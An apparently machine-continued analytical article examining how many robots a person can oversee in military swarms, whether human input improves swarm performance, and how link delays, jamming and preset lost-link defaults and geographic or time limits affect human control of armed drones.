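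The commander wore a virtual reality headset and worked in a building with no view of the swarm. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured the noise in the room. Software used these readings to estimate the commander's mental, physical, speech and listening workload. Every five seconds, it combined these estimates with a value for visual workload into an overall score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate their own workload, stress and fatigue.

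Over twelve shifts, the researchers collected 12,181 usable workload estimates. Of these, 377, or about 3%, were in the overload range, and none were in the underload range. That is roughly half an hour of overload in 17 hours. The longest unbroken period of overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds.

The overload was concentrated in a few difficult periods. On 16 November 2021, while important visitors watched, the team tried to get all 91 of its real vehicles moving at once. Many blocked one another. Commanders usually waited for blocked vehicles to get unstuck on their own, but this time the commander issued extra orders to free them. During those 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates showed overload.

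The longest period of overload came the next day, when almost no vehicles were flying. The radio network kept failing, and the team was restarting its software with 30 simulated vehicles while the commander issued orders that did not go through.

The size of the swarm seems to explain little of this. The shift with the highest share of overload, over 9%, involved only 26 simulated vehicles and took place in a hotel conference room. A shift three days later with around 90 real vehicles had about 0.5%. This comparison is rough, because the shifts differed in many other ways and the team had no speech recordings from the hotel. The commander's own workload ratings for the hour at the hotel were the lowest of any shift, so the software may have overestimated the strain.

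The commanders' explanations fit Lewis's distinction well, since their effort went from constant to proportional to the number of vehicles when they had to choose the vehicles themselves. Both said that choosing individual vehicles for a task added to their workload. One felt "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose, for example when real and simulated drones were mixed and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. Another comment was that without automatic selection the commanders were "stuck in the mud" and could not attend to anything else.

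### What the workload study leaves open

Only two people took part. Both had helped develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Their results show what experts can do, but an army would also need to know how an ordinary soldier performs after a few weeks of training.

The software also had no measurement of visual workload, because the headset had no eye tracker and the researchers' own tracker would not fit under it. They instead used an average from a model of someone supervising a single large drone. This is a serious weakness, because visual workload is the part of the job most likely to grow with the number of robots. One commander thought it accounted for 35% of the total workload, more than any other part.

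The noise meter also worked on only five shifts, and even then for only about a fifth of the readings. The researchers replaced the rest with random values around the average. Stress raised the commanders' heart and breathing rates, which made the software overestimate physical effort. Some of these errors raise the estimate of overload and others lower it, so the true share could be higher or lower than 3%.

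The figure of 100 robots counts the different vehicles that took part, rather than how many were moving at any one moment. On the visitors' day, the commander launched 74 different real vehicles while the visitors watched. The total reached 103 later in the shift, after the team had added 30 simulated ones. The scenario's mock enemies disabled many of the vehicles soon after launch.

Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' workload but not their knowledge of the situation, so a commander could have a comfortable score while missing half of what the swarm was doing. On one occasion, position reports arrived at least half a minute late and the team kept giving orders. "We were flying blind", one commander said. The study is good evidence that an expert can direct about a hundred vehicles without long periods of overload, but much weaker evidence that the expert can keep track of what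 they are doing.

### Keeping track of ten drones, or twenty

Experiments that test what people notice have used far fewer robots. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six professional drone pilots a mixed reality headset that showed up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings in a miniature three-dimensional city. The drones flew themselves, but a pilot could redraw a drone's route or take manual control of one at a time. The researchers tested the pilots' situation awareness by asking them about the mission and its safety.

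The pilots kept track of the situation with five to ten drones. With more than ten, their mental workload rose and they began reacting to problems instead of following the whole fleet. Six pilots are too few to establish an exact limit, and these drones needed more individual attention than a swarm given one shared order would.

The number of robots can also change during a mission, as some run out of battery, crash or come under fire. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect operators, using 34 people online. Each watched seven-second videos in which drones of four colours flocked across a map and one vanished. They then had to say what colour it was and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

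In one study, 16 people watched videos of swarms of 4 to 20 drones that stayed the same size or changed by two from one video to the next. In the other, 18 people saw swarms of 8 to 24, with changes of up to 16. After a small increase, people generally rated their workload the same as or lower than for a swarm of the same size that hadn't just changed. After a small decrease, they generally rated it the same or higher, as if some of the strain of the larger swarm had carried over. Small changes made little difference to accuracy. People were less accurate after the swarm grew by eight or more than when it stayed the same size, and more accurate after it shrank by that much.

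The carried-over strain also disappeared after large changes. The researchers had predicted that larger jumps would move workload ratings further from normal, but the differences shrank. They suggest that surprise caused a mental reset. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and they report averages with error bars rather than statistical tests.

In a real swarm, an operator who loses drones one by one may not feel the job getting easier as quickly as the number of drones falls. Hunt and colleagues recommend adding robots gradually where possible. They also acknowledge that software could do most of this kind of monitoring, leaving the operator to assign tasks and deal with new problems. Software can easily report that a drone has vanished, but it may not be able to identify the cause.

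### Does knowing more help?

Awareness is only worth the effort if it improves decisions. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) examined this with 31 people and 20 simulated robots searching for a target. Participants received warnings about dangerous areas, which they marked on a tablet so that the robots would avoid them. They could also swipe to push nearby robots in one direction. The dangers appeared in scattered places, moved like an enemy patrol or spread like a fire.

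Each person did six five-minute tasks, two with each kind of danger. Twice in each task, the screen went blank and they answered 14 questions about where the robots were, what was happening and what would happen next. Afterwards, they rated their own awareness.

In the second round of tasks, people who answered more questions correctly tended to finish with their robots closer to the target. The correlation between correct answers and distance from the target was −0.61. It was about as strong for questions about perceiving what was there and predicting what came next, but only −0.32 for questions about understanding what it meant. This does not prove that awareness caused the success, because twenty robots gathered around a target are also easier to describe than twenty scattered across a map.

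Practice had mixed results. With scattered dangers, the typical distance from the target fell from 7.8 metres in the first round to 2.5 in the second. It rose from 2.4 to 9.5 metres with moving dangers and did not change significantly with spreading ones. An operator who has learned to manage a swarm in one situation may therefore do badly in another.

People's ratings of their own awareness had no significant correlation with how well they did. The published correlation between those ratings and the test answers is −0.51, which would mean that people who knew more tended to rate their awareness lower. The researchers describe the relationship as positive, so either the sign or their interpretation is wrong. Either way, a commander's confidence in their own awareness is poor evidence that they know what is happening.

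The companion paper, *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), explains how the same team designed the tablet. Their ten principles include showing information so people do not have to remember it, directing attention to what matters, and letting people influence the robots through their surroundings. Marking one dangerous square, for instance, affects every robot that comes near it, so the effort depends on the number of dangers rather than the number of robots.

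At least one robot got closer to the target in 98% of the tasks. More than half the robots reached it in nearly 67% of the tasks, and more than half survived in nearly 94%. These are decent results for operators who were mostly students and had only watched a ten-minute video, although the robots could also find targets without their help. An army would still want to know what the operators missed in the tasks where at least half the robots were lost.

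### Judging what the swarm finds

Even with a good map and a single order for the whole swarm, an operator still has to judge individual cases. Northrop Grumman's swarm found 600 objects in twenty minutes. If one in ten needed a person's judgment, a single operator would have 20 seconds for each of the 60 cases and no time for anything else. If each case took two minutes, the work would need six people.

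Sycara and Lewis note that more operators can share such independent tasks. An army could therefore add people to do the judging as the swarm grows, but this would use up some of the staff that the swarm was meant to save.

A person could also avoid the extra work by approving a whole category at once, such as every armoured vehicle in the valley. This takes only one decision, but the person is approving a rule. The software then judges whether each vehicle fits that rule, and it can be wrong even when it assigns high confidence to its answer.

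None of these experiments tested how many decisions about real attacks one person can make well. Adams and colleagues expect that the commander's workload could increase if recognition were less reliable than it was with OFFSET's tags. Adding live video could increase it further. They had tried video in earlier experiments and found it of little use outdoors because the picture quality and radio links were poor.

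### Everyone behind the one operator

Northrop Grumman's record of 174 robots for one operator is about 13 robots per person across the whole team. Even if an army counted only the commander, the operator and the health engineer, the ratio would be 58 per person.

In Raytheon's team, another person set up the program that passed orders to the vehicles, and others watched for safety and replaced batteries. The person wearing the headset was called the swarm commander, but a colleague chose the plans and tactics and passed on instructions such as which building to search. The job was therefore closer to that of Northrop Grumman's operator than that of its commander. Both of Raytheon's commanders said that talking to colleagues added to their workload, so support staff take up some of the attention they save the commander.

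In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) observed trainees in the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment's course for drone operators. The trainees took turns as mission operator, who assigned tasks and watched the results, and vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries. They managed up to three drones. Even with so few, automatic alerts such as "new detection" sometimes overwhelmed them, and they missed things or responded late. They were also sometimes unsure whether a colleague was giving an order or making a suggestion.

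The exercise used three drones, but this was not a measured limit, and the trainees were learning a new job in wind and low cloud. The course still gives reason for caution about the larger figures, because it shows that alerts and unclear authority can cause trouble even with only a few robots.

### The limits for each role

| Source | People | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Taranta and colleagues | One expert operator, with a team | Up to 174 real |
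| Adams and colleagues | Two developers of the system, with a team | 81 to 93 real on the main days, plus simulated ones |
| Xu and colleagues | Six professional pilots | Up to 15 simulated |
| Wattearachchi and colleagues | 31 people, mostly students | 20 simulated |
| Hunt and colleagues | 34 people recruited online | 4 to 24 on video |
| Stensrud and colleagues | Trainee drone operators | Up to three, real and simulated |

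Nobody in these studies was under fire. Stensrud and colleagues warn that simulators lack real time pressure and emotional stress, which limits how well skills learned in them carry over to live flights. OFFSET participants faced cold, exhaustion and anxious moments, but tags and radio transmitters stood in for the enemy. A soldier in combat would probably manage fewer robots than these figures suggest, though nobody knows how many fewer.

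The evidence suggests that a trained outside commander can direct around a hundred robots on a reconnaissance mission if the software chooses the vehicles and keeps them out of one another's way. The commander can follow the mission through summaries but probably can't follow every robot. Workload rises most when the summaries fail, so an army should plan for those moments.

For a teammate, the number of other members the person's work depends on matters more than fan-out, because a teammate does not have to attend to every robot in turn. According to *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, in the *Australian Army Journal*, these dependencies get harder to manage as a team gains humans or machines, and one member's error can compound as it spreads through the rest.

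On one of the last OFFSET shifts, Raytheon's two commanders ran the swarm together and divided the town between them. One said this lowered their workload, but the other said it raised it, partly because they had to explain what they were doing near the boundary. A teammate who shares streets with the robots could have to explain their actions all the time.

The results give mixed support for the consulted bystander role. Experts could direct a large swarm with little overload, so a high number of robots is not by itself a good reason to limit people to answering questions. The commanders were never underloaded either, which weakens the argument that watching a swarm is mostly idle time, although a busy exercise is a poor test of workload on a quiet border patrol. But pilots drifted into reacting to alarms, which suggests that people will end up partly in the bystander role anyway once there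 are enough drones.

Consultation saves time, but the questions that still reach the human may be the hardest ones. In an experiment in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), operators' heart rates and sweat responses stayed fairly stable while the robots could carry out tasks with little help. Both rose when the robots lacked something they needed and the operators had to send them to look for alternatives. A bystander would mostly be consulted about problems like the latter.

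## Whether human input makes a swarm perform better

Human input may make a swarm perform worse, even when the person can keep up with a hundred robots. The commander is expected to see the whole operation, the teammate to know what is happening nearby, and the consulted bystander to judge the hard cases. Testing whether the person helps requires running the same task with and without them. Few experiments do this, and most of those used simulated robots and student participants.

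### Foraging with a hundred robots

In the 2013 paper *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues had 32 people direct swarms of 50 to 200 simulated robots in five-minute missions. Objects containing information appeared at random places on a map. The robots had to find each object and stay close to it to collect the information before it decayed. Some participants drew a box around a group of robots and gave them a behaviour, such as stopping or heading in one direction. Others placed beacons that changed the behaviour of any robot nearby.

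The researchers then ran the missions without people, using several algorithms. In the simplest, robots moved in a straight line until something blocked them, then turned in a random direction. In another, they also drove to any object they sensed and stayed until they had collected all its information. The best algorithms made robots move away from walls and one another, which spread them across the map. This table shows the average share of the available information that 100 robots collected.

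| Map | People selecting groups | People placing beacons | Random movement | Random movement with stops at objects | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 49% | 38% | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Two rooms | 38% | 33% | 44% | 49% | 53% |
| Scattered obstacles | 36% | 31% | 34% | 40% | 60% |
| Walls and corridors | 35% | 30% | 29% | 30% | 42% |
| Both kinds of obstacle | 37% | 34% | 35% | 33% | 61% |

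Random movement represents an operator who deploys the swarm and then does nothing, so on open ground the participants would have done better by not intervening.

Obstacles narrowed the gap. On the map of walls and corridors, people who selected groups lost just over a quarter of their open-ground score, while the algorithm that stopped at objects lost more than half. Kolling and colleagues conclude that people adapt better to complex terrain. This is fair as a comparison with the simple algorithms, but people started from a lower score on open ground, and on the three hardest maps their scores did not differ significantly from those of the two random-movement algorithms. The best algorithm beat the average participant on every map.

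The researchers wrote the algorithms for this particular mission but gave people only general-purpose behaviours, which favoured the algorithms. The comparison was also partly a test of speed at routine work. To make robots stop at every object, a person using beacons would have needed about 225 actions in five minutes, but participants gave an average of 39 commands with beacons and 56 by selecting groups. People also did worse with larger swarms. Those who selected groups collected 37% with 50 robots but 31% with 200, while the algorithms did about equally well at every size.

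Training might change the result. One operator who had helped develop the system collected 60% on the map of walls and corridors, while the best algorithm averaged 42%. This was a single run, so it proves little, but a professional may be able to add more than the students did.

In 2018 a team that included two of the same researchers got the opposite result. In *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, Nam, Li and colleagues asked 20 people with no experience of swarms to find 100 hidden targets among obstacles. The 32 simulated robots moved as a flock, and the person chose only its direction. People found an average of 74 targets in five minutes, compared with 56 when an algorithm chose the direction. When control could pass between the person and the algorithm, the average was 66.

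One likely reason is that people made one large decision, where to search next, and the robots handled the rest. The competing algorithm may also have been poorly suited to a short mission, since it guaranteed a complete search only if it had enough time. Any comparison of people with autonomous software depends heavily on which software is used, and such software has improved a great deal since 2018.

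### Local and overhead views

A person's contribution also depends on what they can see. Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness*, gave 25 simulated robots ten minutes to gather in one cluster. Each robot turned on the spot if another robot was in view and otherwise drove backwards in a circle. This method works well in an empty arena, but two walls hid the robots from one another and left them in separate groups.

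Most participants could connect to only one robot at a time, which the software picked at random. They could read its sensors or request a small camera image, which took a second to arrive. They could also drive the robot or change what it and its neighbours were doing. One group saw the whole arena from above during the first of its three trials.

| Who directed the robots | View | Robots in the largest cluster |
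|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 42% |
| Untrained people, last trial | One robot's sensors | 51% or 59%, depending on the group |
| Three people with an hour's training | One robot's sensors | 57–69% |
| Three experts from the development team | One robot's sensors | 76–99%, average 85% |
| Untrained people | Overhead | 90% |

Untrained people with the local view did not do significantly better than a program that issued random commands. With the overhead view, they used the same controls to gather about as many robots as the rule could without walls. The controls were therefore good enough, and the main problem was a lack of information.

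The experts' 85% shows that people can partly make up for a poor view, but all three had helped build the system and had practised for several hours. An hour's training helped much less. The experts spent more of their time reading sensors and less driving robots. They also waited longer before their first command, which can help a swarm settle.

This result is discouraging for using a teammate inside the swarm to organize the whole group. However, a soldier in the street has much better senses than a tiny robot with a blurry camera, and would usually have a more local job than gathering every robot in one place. The experiment doesn't test whether such a soldier improves the swarm's performance nearby.

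The result favours an outside commander only if the commander has an overhead view. When the robots are inside a building, or an enemy is jamming their radios, a commander may get only an occasional picture from one of them, much like the participants with the local view. A consulted bystander is in the same position when a drone sends one image and a question. People in all three roles would benefit from a shared map if it is accurate and they have time to look at it.

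### A player among three drones

*Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*, by Popović, Schlafly and colleagues, describes an experiment from about 2023 that came closer to a teammate's situation. Sixteen people wore headsets and collected treasure in a virtual city while three adversaries chased them. Three drones looked for people and marked them on a small map, but could not tell adversaries from pedestrians, so the player had to. After five minutes, players scored one point for each treasure and three for each of their five lives they had left.

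Everyone played under five arrangements. In the first they had no drones, in the second they drew a route for each drone, and in the third they shaded areas on a touch screen for the drones to search. In the fourth, autonomous drones watched the player's blind spots and any people they had found. In the fifth, shared control, the drones combined these priorities with the areas the player had shaded.

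The eight novices, who had each played less than 1,000 hours of video games, scored highest with autonomous drones, while the eight experienced players did best with shared control. However, the novices' scores with autonomous drones were significantly higher only than their scores with drones that needed individual routes, and among experienced players the effect of the arrangement fell just short of statistical significance. The safest conclusion is that novices who are being chased shouldn't also have to plan routes for three drones.

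Even the autonomous drones responded to the player, because the blind spots they watched moved with the player. A teammate may therefore help a swarm most by doing their own work and letting the robots adapt. But participants generally wanted more control. Nearly all preferred the arrangements in which they shaded areas, and only one novice preferred giving no commands.

### Looking for casualties

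Researchers at the University of Southampton built a simulator called HARIS (Human And Robot Interactive Swarm) in which people and drones look for casualties together. *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hunt, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses it to compare swarms with and without human help. By default, five drones investigate twelve possible casualties. Without help, a drone flies all the way to each one to identify it. A person can watch the camera image sharpen as the drone approaches and decide early, so the drone can skip the rest of the trip. The score is the number of classifications per minute multiplied by their accuracy.

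Hunt and colleagues write that even untrained users can increase the swarm's performance, but they report no participant numbers or scores, so the paper demonstrates the simulator without providing evidence for the claim. The scoring formula does show how much a person would have to speed up classification to make up for their errors. If drones working alone are always right, a person who is right 95% of the time has to speed it up by about 5%, and one who is right 64% of the time has to speed it up by 56%.

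Accuracy that low is possible. *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues, 2023) reports a later HARIS experiment that used deliberately difficult images. Nine people who tried the images beforehand answered correctly about 64% of the time. In the experiment, 120 people searched for casualties. The group that could send a drone to take a sharper picture reported a higher workload and more trust in the swarm, but did not correctly identify significantly more casualties. This shows that giving people better pictures and more to do may not improve the result, but the experiment can't show whether people helped, because it had no fully autonomous comparison.

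The clearest comparison using real machines had only three or four ground robots, too few for most definitions of a swarm. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, adapted a DARPA contest in which robots search for objects underground. Two expert operators each did six half-hour runs, directing the robots in three and letting them explore alone in the other three. Each run had 16 objects to find, such as helmets, ropes and a mannequin representing a survivor.

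The robots found 90 of the 96 objects with an operator's direction and 81 without it. Most of the difference came from one pair of runs, on a course where an extra obstacle had left only a narrow gap. The robots found 14 objects there when an operator helped them past the obstacle and 7 when they were alone. In the other five pairs, they found 76 with an operator and 74 without, counting two objects that an operator confirmed just after time ran out.

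The operators rarely drove the robots by remote control. About 70% of the time, the robots ran autonomously under priorities the operator had set. After watching the autonomous runs, one operator decided to "leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". An operator recalled an earlier cave run in which people took over because they did not trust the software, and caused the robots to roll over and get damaged.

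### Swarms directed through language models

With software based on language models, a person can now supply the goal and leave the software to plan the search. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system that turns a single instruction in plain language into a reconnaissance mission for several drones. The drones located the incident they were looking for in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions and failed to locate it in about 11. The researchers have not yet tested how well people detect the system's errors.

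*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* gives better evidence about human checking. In its main simulation, 40 robots dealt with fires, casualties and leaks at a chemical plant. A language model proposed plans, and a person could correct them. When the researchers removed the human check, the plans' quality score fell from 9.8 to 5.9, almost as low as the 5.4 it reached when they instead removed the software that supplied the model with background knowledge.

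The researchers scored plans by comparing them with experts' answers, so human corrections may have raised the scores partly by making the plans more like what a person would write. The benefit of checking also depends on the model. In a separate test, average plan quality ranged from 2.6 with the smallest model to 9.2 with the best. Newer models now outperform all of those tested, so a person might find fewer mistakes to correct.

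The operator also intervened often, making 140 inputs during an 11-minute mission, or about one every five seconds. The operator most often identified or verified things the robots had seen, next most often chose between plans, and less often guided exploration. In the user study, experts interacted with the software more often than non-experts and ended up with slightly better plans, scoring 9.8 against 9.0.

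Neither 2026 study repeats the older comparisons closely enough to overturn them. Like the older results, the two studies suggest that the useful human work is moving from directing robots to setting goals and checking plans.

### Goals, context and surprises

Grosh and Goodrich (2020) looked at earlier experiments in *Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms* and found that people seem better at strategy than at fine control. In one study, people made a swarm worse at covering an area but better at intercepting intruders, because they could anticipate what the intruders were trying to do.

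The evidence that human input helps is strongest when people set goals for the swarm. In *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction*, Patel, Xu and Pinciroli (2019) asked ten people to have small robots push an object into a marked area. When people could only move the robots, they used a median of 52 commands. When they could also drag a virtual copy of the object to its destination, the median was one. The number of commands measures effort rather than the quality of the result, but a person who needs only one has more time to watch for problems.

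The value of human knowledge of context is harder to test fairly. In the tablet study by Wattearachchi and colleagues, people knew about dangers that the robots could not detect only because the experiment sent them warnings, which software could have passed directly to the robots. A soldier's knowledge of a local feud would be much harder to automate, but none of these experiments gave participants anything like it.

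Surprises are a good reason to have a person available, as the narrow gap showed, though a surprise is often a case that the designers left out. Patel and colleagues also had five robots move two objects, with only one robot assigned to the second. In most trials, the second object reached its destination only because a person sent more robots. A programmer could easily automate that decision. People will probably remain useful longest for problems that nobody has foreseen, which are also the hardest to test in an experiment.

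Human steering sometimes helps. People who chose a direction for the whole flock did better than the algorithm, and taking over a robot can get it past an obstacle. Steering seems to hurt performance most when people have to direct many small groups or do something the robots already do well.

This pattern suits an outside commander who sets goals and priorities, and also a consulted bystander if the swarm can detect that it is in trouble. A robot stuck at a narrow gap may not register any uncertainty, so a better trigger for asking for help might be that the team has covered no new ground for five minutes. The teammate role has the least support because these experiments hardly test what a person can learn from being within the swarm.

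### Performance and oversight

Human input can be worth having even if it lowers a swarm's search score. Suppose a swarm would make a lethal mistake in one mission out of 200, and a person watching it would prevent most of these mistakes but slow every search by 5%. A study with 12 runs would have only about a 6% chance of including even one such mistake, and it would take about 600 runs to raise that chance to 95%. A researcher who stopped after 12 runs would probably report only that the person had slowed the search.

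The scoring can also obscure which results matter most. In HARIS, mistaking a log for a casualty lowers accuracy as much as mistaking a casualty for a log, although the first error wastes a rescuer's time and the second could leave somebody to die. An army using an armed swarm would care far more about one attack on the wrong vehicle than about finding the right one a minute sooner.

Even in the fully autonomous runs with real robots, where operators could not steer, people still made some decisions. An operator confirmed every object because the detection software raised many false alarms, and a member of staff followed each robot, ready to stop it. The robots had two safety incidents with an operator directing them and three without, which is too few to show a difference. If a person's steering makes a swarm perform worse, armies could likewise remove the steering controls while still letting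 that person stop the robots.

Someone who only watches a swarm must still be able to judge what it is doing. Nam and colleagues asked participants during each search how much they trusted the swarm. People who were steering found the most targets, but their trust had almost no relation to how well the search was going. When they could only watch, the relation was slightly stronger but still very weak, with a correlation of 0.14. This suggests that steering may leave people less able to judge how well the swarm is doing, although trusting a swarm is not the same as knowing how well it is doing.

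A swarm can perform well and still be hard to understand. The expert operators in the underground search said the robots' choices were not always clear, even when the robots did as well alone as with help. An officer in that position might be satisfied with the result but unable to explain why the robots went where they did.

A few researchers do test parts of oversight directly. IMT Atlantique's *Augmented Reality and Tangible User Interface* includes an experiment on how well people perceive and anticipate fragmentation, the breakdown of a swarm's communication and coordination. A broader test could plant errors, such as a false label on an ambulance or a drone that crosses a boundary. Researchers would record how often people noticed the errors, how long they took to stop the swarm and how often they stopped it when nothing was wrong. Some missions should have no planted errors, because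 people who expect a fault every few minutes will watch more closely than a soldier who has not seen one for a month.

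## What happens when the link fails or the answer comes late

All three roles depend on messages getting through, but they need different links. An outside commander may need a link to a swarm many kilometres away for the whole mission. A teammate also needs a constant link, but only a short one to the nearest robots. A bystander can go for hours without a link but needs one when the swarm sends a question.

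In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. A drone receives a signal about 10,000 times stronger from a soldier 100 metres away than from a commander 10 kilometres away with the same radio. But the soldier is probably closer to the enemy's jammers, which drown out signals with radio noise. The bystander may be the last to notice that the link has failed, because the swarm is normally silent between questions.

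A link can also do harm by being slow.

### Steering with an old picture

A person steering a swarm over a slow link sees where the robots were some time ago, and the robots move again before an order reaches them. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) measured this effect in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*. Each of their 21 participants ran three missions with 40 simulated robots.

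The robots searched an open area 100 metres square for 40 targets. They could sense targets and one another only within four metres. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm found few targets. People could stop the robots, send them all in one direction, or switch on a spacing rule that pushed crowded robots apart and drew distant neighbours together.

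In one mission, messages arrived immediately. In another, they took 10 seconds each way, so people saw the effect of an order 20 seconds after giving it, and a robot could have moved 10 metres by then. The third had the same delay, but the screen also showed a shadow where each robot would probably be when the next order reached it.

| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with predicted positions |
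|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Coverage of the areas richest in targets (square metres per second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Orders given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectedness of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

People lost about 16% of the targets because of the delay. The predicted positions recovered roughly two-thirds of that loss, and Walker and colleagues conclude that the predictions removed the problem. That conclusion is a little strong for a study of 21 people, since finding no significant difference from the mission without delay doesn't show that the results were equal. The robots were also easy to predict because they moved at a constant speed across open ground. Drones that turn to avoid buildings or react to an enemy would be much harder to predict.

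More surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that the delayed swarms held together better. The score in that row is zero when a swarm has split into separate groups and higher when more links hold it together. People had to wait to see what each order had done, so they gave fewer orders, and the robots had more time to settle.

The researchers named this effect neglect benevolence. A later paper, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, defines it as the idea that a swarm may perform better if the operator waits for some time between commands. Fan-out is based on the opposite assumption, that a robot's performance gets worse the longer a person leaves it alone.

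### Why an early order can make things worse

In the experiment, each robot misread the ordered direction by a random amount. Every two seconds, it corrected its direction by averaging it with those of the neighbours it could sense.

Suppose three drones fly side by side, and each can sense only the drones next to it. The commander orders a course of 90 degrees, due east, but the drones take it as 60, 90 and 150. Each drone then averages its course with those of its neighbors. After one round they are on 75, 100 and 120. After three rounds they are on about 93, 99 and 104, and the gap between the outer two has shrunk from 90 degrees to 11.

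If the commander sends a correction after the first round, all three drones misread the new order and their headings diverge again. As they fly apart, drones that can no longer sense their neighbours can't use them to correct course, so a series of quick corrections can break up the swarm. Waiting lets the drones agree on a heading, but not necessarily the right one. These three would settle on about 99 degrees, 9 degrees off the ordered heading.

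The spacing rule caused a similar problem. When a robot moved to adjust its spacing, its neighbours could mistake this for a change of course. People who used the rule after most of their orders had better-connected swarms, but the swarms strayed further from the ordered direction. Even with the delay, people often switched the rule on before they could have seen the effect of their last order.

This experiment gives only limited support for waiting. The delayed swarms held together better but found fewer targets, and the researchers did not tell people how long to wait. To know when to wait, an operator has to understand the swarm's present state and predict how an order will affect it. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* calls both very challenging, and they are harder when the operator's information about the swarm is out of date.

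Waiting is also a mistake when somebody needs to stop the swarm, because robots can switch off their motors without first agreeing on a direction. With a ten-second delay each way, a stop order arrives at least 20 seconds after the event that prompted it. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 400 metres in that time, plus whatever distance it flies while the person decides.

An answer can be late even over a perfect link if the person has other questions to answer first. If a drone requests permission to attack a truck and a "yes" arrives three minutes later, a family may have walked up to the truck. Approval should expire, perhaps after 30 seconds, and the drone should then send a new picture and request permission again. A late "no" is much less dangerous, provided the drone has held its fire while waiting.

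### What the swarm does when it receives nothing

Engineers and officers have to decide before launch what a swarm will do if it loses contact. There are roughly four options.

| Default | What people still control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The swarm starts nothing new without them | Aircraft use up their power while they wait |
| Return | The swarm abandons or pauses the mission | An enemy can send it home with a jammer |
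| Continue within preset limits | The area, the duration and the permitted actions | The limits may be out of date |
| Act on its own judgment | The original goal | Nobody can correct a mistake |

An enemy who learns what a drone does when it loses its link can exploit that behavior. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that does this to Russian drones. When the unit jams them, some drones keep flying and others turn back to the last place they had a stable signal. When one turns back, the unit stops jamming and the drone comes forward again. By repeating this, the soldiers can keep it circling until it runs out of fuel.

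The same unit has also impersonated drones' operators. For a time, it could send a drone a command to disconnect from its controller and reconnect. The drone would disconnect, fail to reconnect and fall to the ground. Similarly, if the drones in a swarm can't check who sent an emergency stop signal, the enemy can use it to stop the swarm too.

Somebody also has to choose how long the silence must last before the default takes effect. If a swarm turns for home after five seconds, even brief losses of signal will interrupt the mission. If it waits for a minute, a drone at 20 metres a second will fly 1.2 kilometres under instructions that nobody can change.

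Some drones in a swarm may lose contact while others keep it. If each drone followed its own default, ten of thirty might fly home and leave gaps in the search. The drones could instead relay messages through any neighbour that still had a link, as some of OFFSET's robots did. The default would then take effect only when no drone in the group could reach a person.

Once every link has failed, the drones' default behaviour matters more than the human's role. Suppose three armies send armed drones into the same valley. One has a commander at headquarters, another has a soldier among the drones, and a third has an officer on call. An enemy then jams all their radios. If the drones are set to return without attacking, nobody loses control of a decision to kill. If they are set to attack every vehicle that looks military, all three people lose that control, whatever their roles. The soldier may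 still be able to see what is happening but can't stop it.

When the link fails or the answer comes late, the most important act of oversight was setting the swarm's default before launch. The person who set it may have been a programmer or staff officer with none of the three roles. Whoever has one of those roles needs at least to know the default, and should have the authority to reject a mission if the default is unsuitable.

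An army can also set different defaults for different tasks. A swarm that loses contact could keep mapping a valley, leave its weapons switched off, and return after 20 minutes.

### Limits of area and time

A limit set in advance works without a radio link. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that all military operations have limits in time and space, partly to keep friendly forces out of one another's way. They add that decision makers could use such limits to control a swarm.

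In the Perdix test, planners had to supply a box of airspace instead of individual flight plans. A flight plan specifies where one aircraft will be at each moment, while a box specifies only the space the whole group must stay inside, so that other aircraft can avoid it. The idea was not entirely new to the military, since fighter pilots already search assigned areas for targets they know are there but haven't located.

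A box can greatly reduce the uncertainty about where a drone is. A drone that flies at 15 metres a second for half an hour could end up anywhere within 27 kilometres of its launch point, an area of about 2,300 square kilometres. A box of four kilometres by three reduces that area to 12 square kilometres. The box also limits what the swarm can do. If it ends at a river, the drones can't follow a truck across the bridge.

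Conditions inside the box can change after it is drawn. A commander may draw it around an empty farm, and refugees may arrive an hour later. A time limit helps by restricting how old the commander's information can become. Ten minutes might be reasonable for an open stretch of sea but far too long for a crossroads.

Time limits are also harder to jam because they require only a clock. A drone must track its position to stay inside a box, and an enemy who jams its radio link may also jam satellite navigation. The drone may then cross the boundary without detecting it. An armed swarm should probably have both limits and switch off its weapons when it can no longer reliably determine its position.

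### What jamming has done to human involvement in Ukraine

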